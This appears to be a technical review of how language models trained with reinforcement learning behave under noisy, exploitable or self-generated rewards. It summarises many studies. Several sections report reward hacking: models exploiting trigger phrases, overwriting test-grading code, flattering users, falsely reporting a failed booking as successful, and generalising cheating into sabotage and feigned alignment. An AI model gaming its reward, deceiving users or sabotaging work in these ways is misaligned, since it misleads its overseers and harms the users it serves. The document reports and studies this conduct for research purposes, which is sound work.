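Real judge models did worse than these rates might suggest. The trained model's best score was 87.1 when Qwen3 30B predicted the test results, but 70.4 when the 4B version did. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs. With the 4B judge, the reward kept rising while the true score fell, which random errors would not explain. Each judge was used in only one run.

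These experiments can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. In the runs that varied the two rates separately, each group's advantages stayed the same, reversed or became zero, and swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of each outcome.

### Why other studies found large losses

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts on individual answers and found much larger drops in accuracy. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, Qwen3-4B reached 39.5% on MATH, compared with 52.2% with clean rewards. When those rates rose to 30% and 40%, it reached only 24.9%. Across their models and noise levels, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

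The training setup is part of the explanation. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. With a fixed length and a KL penalty, slower learning leads to a lower final score. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score with noisy rewards by about six points. Errors in single answers also seem to be the more harmful pattern in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues.

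The effect of noise also depends on the model, but neither the Qwen nor the Llama models were consistently more robust. The noise that lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 12.8 points lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by only 1.8. But in a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. J was still 0.4 at 30%, so the theory would have predicted slow learning rather than collapse.

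*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces such differences to the data a model was trained on before this stage. Qwen models coped with corrupted answer keys in maths and science, where they had extensive earlier training. On graph puzzles, which such training seldom covers, Qwen deteriorated once half the keys were wrong, as Llama did in maths. Llama's reward during training was much the same at every noise level, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers. After further training on maths text and worked reasoning, a Llama model learned successfully from noisy rewards, so the weakness isn't inherent to the model family.

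Wrong answer keys also differ from random reward errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with some or all of the answer keys replaced by the model's own wrong answers. When every key was wrong, accuracy was 8.5–10 points lower than with correct keys, depending on the benchmark. When 10% were wrong, accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average.

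A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up, so its errors aren't random. J for that question is zero or negative, even if the average J over all questions is well above zero. The reward is easy to earn when the model already tends to give that wrong answer. Average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones.

Ordinary human mistakes do similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected their sample of database-query tasks, 62% of which had annotation errors. Five models trained on the corrected set outperformed the same models trained on the originals by 5.7–12.1%. A team whose errors come from its answer key will therefore learn little from studies of random flips and would do better to check the key.

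### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and a team knows their rates, it can adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel on average. *Backward correction* replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

For the checker with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, an accepted answer now gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. The average reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as with an error-free checker.

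Cai and colleagues proposed a forward and a backward correction in 2025. *Forward correction* needs only the false negative rate (FNR), because training depends on the difference between the average weights of right and wrong answers. For example, if accepted answers get a weight of FNR and rejected answers get FNR − 1, the average weight of right answers is zero, whatever the false positive rate.

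| | Accepted | Rejected | Average for a right answer | Average for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Backward correction | 1.14 | −0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.7 |

The false negative rate is also easier to estimate during training than the false positive rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, having a small judge model check about 10% of a rule's rejections is enough to estimate it.

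GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a backward correction because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out the division or divide by an estimate of how much the true rewards vary. Without the division, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This restores the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty without identifying which rewards are wrong, and it magnifies chance variation by the same factor, which is 10 when J is 0.1.

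To estimate the error rates of real reward models, the researchers set aside 20% of the training questions and tested the reward models on correct answers and deliberately damaged ones. Correcting the rewards for these errors produced the largest gain on school maths problems, where Llama-3.2-1B's score rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming, Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 9.0% to 10.5%.

The experiments also included a version of the correction that GRPO cancels, so training should be the same as with no correction. That run scored 72.8%, while the uncorrected run scored 76.5%. If this 3.7-point difference is chance, many of the reported gains are no larger than the variation between runs.

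Correction also fails when the errors aren't random. Zhu and Kang tested forward correction with the true noise rates on a maths set where half the answer keys were wrong, and it did no better than plain GRPO. On the database queries, it made one model significantly worse. Correcting for an average error rate can't repair a question whose key always rewards the same wrong answer. When J is close to zero, there is hardly any signal to restore, and error rates measured on damaged answers may not match the rates for the model's own mistakes. No published work tests either form of correction against errors that the model can learn to exploit.

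### Noisy preference labels

People's choices between two answers contain errors as well, through inattention or a misread question. The backward correction comes from work by Natarajan and colleagues in 2013 on classifiers trained with mislabelled examples, and it carries over directly to the reward models that learn from such choices. Suppose a fraction ε of the recorded choices are the reverse of what the person meant. J is then 1 − 2ε. During training, a *loss* measures how badly the reward model predicts each choice, and the corrected version is:

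((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the loss on the intended choices. The forward alternative builds the reversals into the prediction. If ε is 20%, a reward model that assigns 100% probability to a person preferring answer A should predict an 80% chance that the recorded choice is A. A single contrary label is then weak evidence, so it can change the scores only slightly.

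Randomly flipped labels are a poor model of much human disagreement, though. People disagree more when two answers are close in quality, and some disagreements reflect real differences in taste. If reviewers consistently prefer longer answers, the correction will treat that preference as genuine. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which noise depended on features of the options. This noise significantly degraded a leading noise-robust method in some settings, where a method with no explicit correction often did better. Other methods don't assume a single error rate. Bukharin and colleagues (2024), for example, treat wrong labels as rare outliers and reduce their influence.

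### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. This was unexpected because J is zero for a random reward, so a model should learn nothing from it. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

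Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, it never stops a token with a probability of 90% from rising, because a 20% increase would take it above 100%, but it does stop a rare token. Random pushes up and down therefore no longer cancel, and training may strengthen what the model already tends to do. One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is reasoning in the style of program code, which helps it with maths.

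The second explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the benchmark was in the model's earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve memorized answers. On a new, uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

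A third group of researchers calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful signal. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which they attribute to the strength of the model. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so the cause is still unsettled. Of the three explanations, contamination has the most direct evidence and fits the disappointing result on AIME 2025, but it doesn't explain the gains in other model families.

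*Spurious Rewards* also reported large gains from training on wrong answers alone. Zhu and Kang checked those answers with GPT-5 and by hand, and found that at least 16.4% were right, because the original check had missed alternative solutions and equivalent ways of writing the same answer. After they removed these, training on wrong answers did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in the required box. Much of the apparent gain in reasoning can therefore come from learning the answer format. The finding doesn't apply to random rewards, which never used the answers.

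A study that reports learning from a poor reward now has several other explanations to rule out:

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model learned to finish its answers and put them in the right format | Train a copy on a reward for format alone |
| Training strengthened existing habits | Train a copy on random rewards, and repeat the experiment with another model family |
| The model had seen the benchmark | Use questions published after the model, and test whether it can complete the old ones |
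| The model answers more consistently but can't solve anything new | Report success over many attempts as well as one |
| The best run or checkpoint was lucky | Repeat the training and compare at a step chosen in advance |

In Zhu and Kang's experiment, testing with one attempt per question hid the damage from training on wrong keys. The trained model beat the original when each had one attempt, but solved fewer problems when both had several. The control that studies most often lack is a second model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. The choice of checkpoint can matter just as much. With half the groups flipped, the best scores in the runs by Plesner and colleagues averaged 59.9, compared with 48.7 for the untrained model, but scores at the fixed late steps averaged only 35.5.

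## Training on rewards with errors the model can exploit

Random errors reward different wrong answers each time, so their effects mostly cancel. An error that depends on a feature of the answer, such as a phrase or a format, rewards that feature whenever it appears. If the model can produce the feature, training may make it more common, and an error that was rare at the start can eventually determine nearly every reward.

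### How a rare error spreads

Suppose a model solves 20% of its training problems, and 1% of its answers contain a phrase that always makes the checker accept the answer. Answers with the phrase earn a reward of 1, while answers without it earn 0.2 on average. If each update multiplied the odds of the phrase by 1.08 and nothing else changed, half of all answers would contain it after 60 updates and 99% after 120.

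An audit at the start of training would find that the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, so J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is 0.99. After 120 updates, the same checker accepts 99% of wrong answers, and J is 0.01.

A phrase that began in only one answer out of 10,000 would still reach half of all answers after 120 updates. But a model learns only from answers it writes. With 256 answers per update, the phrase would appear about once in 39 updates, and it might vanish by chance before it could spread. The model is also learning to solve the problems, which raises the reward for ordinary answers and reduces the phrase's advantage.

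### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an error-free checker, added one kind of error at a time, and trained two models for 500 updates with each version. The table shows the percentage of 500 new sums that the models solved in one attempt after training.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
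|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. Random errors lowered final scores by a few points, and both models learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. The last three errors did far more damage because the models learned to trigger them.

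The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned a whole style of answer along with each word. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly solved the sum correctly. They stopped improving because every answer received the full reward, so there were no differences in reward to learn from. With "python", they wrote what looked like a program and its output, but no program ran and the number was arbitrary.

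Egashira and colleagues describe this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They calculate advantages from error-free rewards and average them over the answers that contain the trigger. The result is positive if those answers tend to be better than the others in their groups. To test the idea, they trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different checkers, each of which accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

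| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The first two phrases occur in correct solutions, so they spread and training levelled off early. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common. It disappeared, although the simple calculation above would have predicted its spread too. Egashira and colleagues attribute its decline to training also reinforcing correct solutions, which seldom contained it.

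A trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" got a wrong answer accepted only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger and training went almost as well as with an error-free checker. This is probably because a model that can solve 86% of the sums earns more reward by solving them than by using the trigger, provided it learns to solve them before it comes to rely on the trigger. Alternating between judges with different weaknesses might therefore help, although the experiment didn't test this.

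The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. When the checker accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted both. But training went worse, probably because the reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. A checker that rejected every answer written in English initially rejected nearly all right answers, yet it only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Accuracy recovered in both cases, but users might not want either behavior.

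The main results also held for a 32-billion-parameter model and two other training algorithms, but they depended on the starting model. A Qwen model that already followed instructions never wrote "python", so that error had no effect. Accepting near misses made its accuracy collapse at most of the tolerances tested. These results come from one arithmetic task with artificial errors, so the patterns are more informative than the exact numbers.

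### Leaky tests that did little harm

An incomplete test suite also errs consistently, accepting the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the damage by training two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python tasks from MBPP. Rewards for one version came from the original tests, about three per task, and rewards for the other came from a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang ran each version five times.

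After 400 updates, the version with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward, but its accuracy on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. False positives made up about 15% of its rewarded programs throughout training. Two other small models showed no increase in false positives over 800 updates, although the test of one could have missed a modest rise.

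The errors probably did little harm because they had little in common. "Python" worked for every sum, but a wrong program that passes one task's tests usually doesn't help a model pass another's. On the task whose tests most persistently passed wrong programs, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. The models had also made the same kinds of mistake before training, so the tests were rewarding existing errors rather than introducing new ones. These were small models on short tasks, and larger models might find exploits that work on more tasks.

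Editing the tests is one such exploit. In a study that Gupta and Joshi survey, Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It eventually cheated on 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks. Models in that study first tried to cheat and failed, then went back to writing real solutions, and only later succeeded at cheating. This happened most readily when the tasks were so hard that real solutions seldom earned a reward.

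### When the checker is a judge model

Judge models also have weaknesses that a model can exploit on many different questions. In one study in the survey, 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock phrase, which contained no solution but which the judge accepted. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on competition maths collapsed, mostly within about 170 updates, as the model stopped attempting the problems. Training with a reward model that scored reasoning steps led to a less complete failure, in which accuracy on school maths fell from 71% to 31%.

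The time a model takes to exploit an error in the reward varies widely. When researchers deliberately gave judges eight different biases, models exploited six, after 68 to 478 updates. Models took longer to find biases that had less to do with the task. A short trial run can therefore end before the model finds the error.

A stronger judge may only make the problem harder to detect. In one experiment, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict avoided the obvious failures, but the model trained with them learned answers that also fooled the separate judge meant to measure true quality. The model's 89.6% win rate in creative writing was evidence of this exploit.

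Errors can also come from the judge's instructions. If the criteria leave out something important, a better judge won't fix the problem. In a study of medical answers, a strong judge applied its list of criteria without becoming less accurate over time, but judges who didn't use the list preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Researchers had measured the same problem in reward models before automatic checkers became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people to choose between pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those choices. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the large one to measure the true reward.

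The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true reward rose, peaked and fell. The formulas for this curve use d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. When the optimisation consists of choosing the best of n answers, the true reward is

d(α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it is

d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain from optimisation and β describes how quickly the errors in the reward model undo it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the first formula gives:

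| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

The gain peaks at a distance of α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a distance of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 to about 3.2. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although this result may depend on the training settings.

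Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Correcting for a bias towards long answers didn't prevent over-optimisation in these methods and may have made it worse. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, performance can start to decline before the model has gone through its training data once.

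A more recent question is how far a given amount of preference data allows a team to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the team allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by only 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It leaves out constants that vary from task to task, so a team still has to measure where its own peak lies.

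### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval is another imperfect reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

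The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This reward is informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

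None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether to launch the update measured sycophancy. The model did well on standard evaluations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the A/B test liked it.

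The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model gets more reward in training and then does better in the test. A useful check has to measure something else, such as whether the model sticks to a correct answer when a user objects.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, even when metrics look good, and to consider an optional trial phase for interested users. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes the changes one at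 a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

### Learning to please or manipulate users

An experiment at Meta gives a clearer measurement because it varied only the weight on user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's messages would receive a heart reaction. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with different weights on that prediction and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

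| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and with the highest weight it sometimes did so repeatedly while the user was still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% gain was small in absolute terms, raising the share of messages with a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%.

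The reward model had looked very reliable beforehand, because its scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in heart reactions. But Han and colleagues hadn't trained any of those versions to score well with it. A measure that accurately predicts approval for such models can still give a bad result once a model is trained to score well on it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from other language models that played the users. The model learned to say that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed and the user couldn't see the error. It also learned to encourage drug use or violence when simulated users wanted approval for it.

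In the counselling conversations, the model learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of the users rewarded it. It recognised those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with the rest. Training didn't change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests didn't include such users.

Two remedies partly backfired. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, improved the model's safety scores but hardly reduced its harmful behaviour in counselling. The second remedy used another language model to screen out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began to discourage users from booking at all, which the screening model found harder to recognise. The simulated ratings were more exploitable than most real ones, so the experiment shows that models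 can learn such behaviour from this kind of reward, but not how often this happens in products.

### Effects beyond the training task

Learning to cheat on one task can change how a model behaves on others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on exploitable coding tasks from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat. It also began cooperating with malicious users, attempting sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims, although the training hadn't rewarded any of these. Safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent.

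Whether exploiting the reward counts as cheating seems to affect the model's wider behaviour. When the training instructions presented it as acceptable, the model still did it, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This may be why ordinary checker errors are less likely to cause wider misbehaviour. Zhang notes that the wrong programs that passed the MBPP tests looked like honest attempts, but no experiment there tested their effect on wider behaviour.

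Later studies suggest that cheating can spread and persist. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models learned from another model's transcripts, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, two of the six started cheating and their true reward collapsed. Zhang cites work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which cheating fell to 3% of attempts in a version trained on the true reward, but the underlying ability remained. A low rate of visible cheating is therefore weak evidence that later training has removed the ability.

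Training on flawed rewards can also reduce a model's general ability, even when the model does nothing that resembles cheating. One experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B with false verdicts, some of which depended on the answer's format, and the model's score on a science test outside the training task fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

### Comparing remedies

The first row of the table comes from Zhang and the fourth from Egashira and colleagues. The other rows come from studies in the survey by Gupta and Joshi.

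| Remedy | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the worst test suites | Repairing 18 of 250 would remove about half of the false positives | Better tests hardly changed accuracy on new tasks |
| Close loopholes in the software that grades agents | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with the same success on tasks | The evidence comes from evaluation, not training |
| Train the judge to reject inputs that fooled it | Average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses disappeared | A new search found inputs that still worked 9–31% of the time |
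| Use an error-free checker for some updates | One update in ten prevented plateaus, and one in two prevented collapse | The model usually kept producing the trigger |
| Reduce the reward when internal activations resemble cheating | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and tasks solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0% | One exploit, and it needs access to the activations |

Repairing tests is a good first step because a team can find the weak ones before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Some of the apparent errors were faults in the larger set, so both sets need checking. Repair also makes the training reward a more accurate measure of progress, even if the model doesn't improve much.

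Hardening a judge removes the weaknesses that someone has found, but training may then expose others. The results in the table come from a single pairing of a judge and a trained model. Measuring accuracy on a fixed test set is no substitute for testing the judge in training, since one reward model resisted deliberate attacks but still failed when a model was trained against it.

Periodic updates from a trusted checker are enough to escape a plateau, though slowly. Once every answer contains the trigger, the flawed checker gives them all the same reward, so the model learns almost entirely from the trusted updates. In a collapse, the flawed checker destroys the model's ability between trusted updates, so they have to be more frequent. This method suits tasks where an accurate check exists but requires too many resources to use every time.

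Tracking true reward helps a team decide when to stop training and which saved version to keep, though it doesn't prevent exploitation. A person or a much stronger checker can score a random sample of the model's latest answers at regular intervals. With 200 answers, the estimate is accurate to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to notice that the checker used in training now accepts 85% of answers when only 60% are right. These scores should not be used in the reward, or the model may learn to exploit that check as well.

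### Warning signs in a training run

Several changes should make a team read the model's answers before it continues:

- The training reward keeps rising while the true reward stays level or falls. This is the clearest sign, and a team can see it only if it measures both.
- The checker accepts a growing share of wrong answers. In some of the arithmetic runs its false positive rate was close to 100% by about update 50, so a first audit at update 100 would have come too late.
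- Whole groups start to earn the full reward on questions that the model could seldom solve before.
- One phrase, format or language becomes much more common. Comparing word counts with those of the starting model would have revealed "python", "Certainly" and "bye".
- Answers suddenly become very short or very long. Some of the collapsing arithmetic runs produced such long answers that they ran out of time.
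- The model tries to edit tests or grading software, even if it fails. Failed attempts can stop for a while and succeed later.
- Scores fall on tasks outside the training set.
- People who use the model say that something feels wrong while the ratings improve.

Smooth training curves don't rule out a problem, and an average can hide harm to a small group of users. Reading accepted answers from each type of task and user, including the rare ones, is slow but catches problems that existing tests weren't designed to find.

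## Training on rewards the model produces itself

Answer keys, test suites and human ratings take work to produce, and nobody may know the answers to the hardest problems. A team can avoid this work by computing the reward from the model's own output, and training then needs only a list of questions. Nothing outside the model corrects its mistakes, but the training often improves the model for a while before the method fails.

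Suppose a model answers the same maths question 16 times. There are three common ways to reward these answers without outside feedback:

| Reward | An answer earns more when |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Its final result matches the most common result among the 16 |
| Confidence | The model was sure of each word as it wrote the answer |
| Own judgement | The same model approves the answer when asked to check it |

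Agreement usually takes the form of a *majority-vote reward*, which is 1 if an answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. It requires answers that software can compare, so it suits numerical answers better than essays. The other two work with any text.

### A model as its own judge

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced people's judgements of harmfulness with a model's. The model answered requests meant to elicit harmful answers, then criticised and revised its answers using written principles (the "constitution"). The researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. In a second stage, the model wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the answer in each pair that better followed a principle. The researchers used those choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People still wrote the principles and many of the requests, and compared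 answers for helpfulness.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) had one model both write and score answers. Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each new request and scored each out of five. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. After two rounds, the model's answers won 20.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's, up from 9.9%. However, the answers had also more than doubled in length, and a model judged the comparisons. Model judges tend to favour longer answers. The outside input was a few thousand human-written examples, including rankings that taught the model to score.

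A more recent experiment removed most of this help. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model solved each puzzle, then judged whether its solution was correct, and was rewarded according to that verdict. This raised accuracy more than a reward based on its confidence did. Around update 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered, and the true reward rose throughout.

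The result depended on the starting model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without instruction training learned with only one of two checking prompts. The instruction-trained version learned with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%. Countdown is a favourable case because checking a sum is far easier than finding one. A short program could check the sums without error, so the experiment matters mainly for tasks where checking is easy but nobody can write a program to do it.

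DeepSeekMath-V2 applied the idea to proofs, but its checkers had first learned from experts' scores. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

### How majority votes sharpen a model's answers

Majority-vote rewards became popular after *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on test questions without the answers. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, the most common result became the label, and 32 of the answers were used for training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The gains were smaller where the model knew less. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500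 and 17 on the hardest.

The derivation by He and colleagues shows what such a reward does to a single question. It starts from training that maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the current model)

where β sets how strongly training discourages change. By a standard result, the best solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else. If the majority answer has a share p, its new share is

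p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 1, so the factor is e, or about 2.72. The model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30%, and other answers the rest of the time. In the first update, the wrong answer's weight becomes 0.40 × 2.72, or 1.09, and all the other answers keep their combined weight of 0.60. Dividing by the total of 1.69 gives the wrong answer 64% and the right one 18%.

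| Updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 3% |

A real update moves in the same direction but only part of the way to this solution, so the table shows the most that each update could do. As long as the majority answer doesn't change, its share approaches 100% over repeated updates, which is called *sharpening*. If the right answer had started at 40%, it would have risen to 83% after two updates. On this account, training can make the model answer correctly in a single attempt when it already gets the question right by voting, but it can't correct a wrong majority answer.

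Taking more samples doesn't necessarily make the majority vote more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two errors: the model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may fail to show which answer is most common. In the example, if the other answers are all different, the right answer wins by luck in about 29% of votes over 8 samples and about 15% of votes over 64. A larger sample reduces the second error, so when the model's most common answer is wrong, the vote selects it more consistently.

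To test the account, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and only its confidence grew. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Early gains and later collapse

On a large set of questions, sharpening raises accuracy at first. He et al. trained the same model on about 17,000 competition problems with five self-generated rewards. Early on, majority-vote training matched or exceeded training with true answers on three benchmarks, but accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five methods, though they failed in different ways.

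| Reward | What it measures | How training fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on the final result | Accuracy declines slowly |
| Self-certainty | How far each next-word prediction is from treating all words as equally likely | Accuracy declines slowly |
| Probability | The probability of the whole answer | Answers become very short |
| Token-level entropy | Average uncertainty over the possible next tokens | The model repeats itself |
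| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens it chose | The model repeats itself |

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every extra token lowers it. At 90% per token, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 12%, and one of 40 tokens has a probability of 1.5%. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty for length, but the model can then raise its average confidence by padding an answer with copies of a sentence, because each new copy is easy to predict after the first several. Both are *exploitable errors* in the earlier sense, and they arise without a judge model.

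Tuning the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per question mostly affected how soon the decline began. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates. In a majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates. In another study they cite, the share of right answers in training fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

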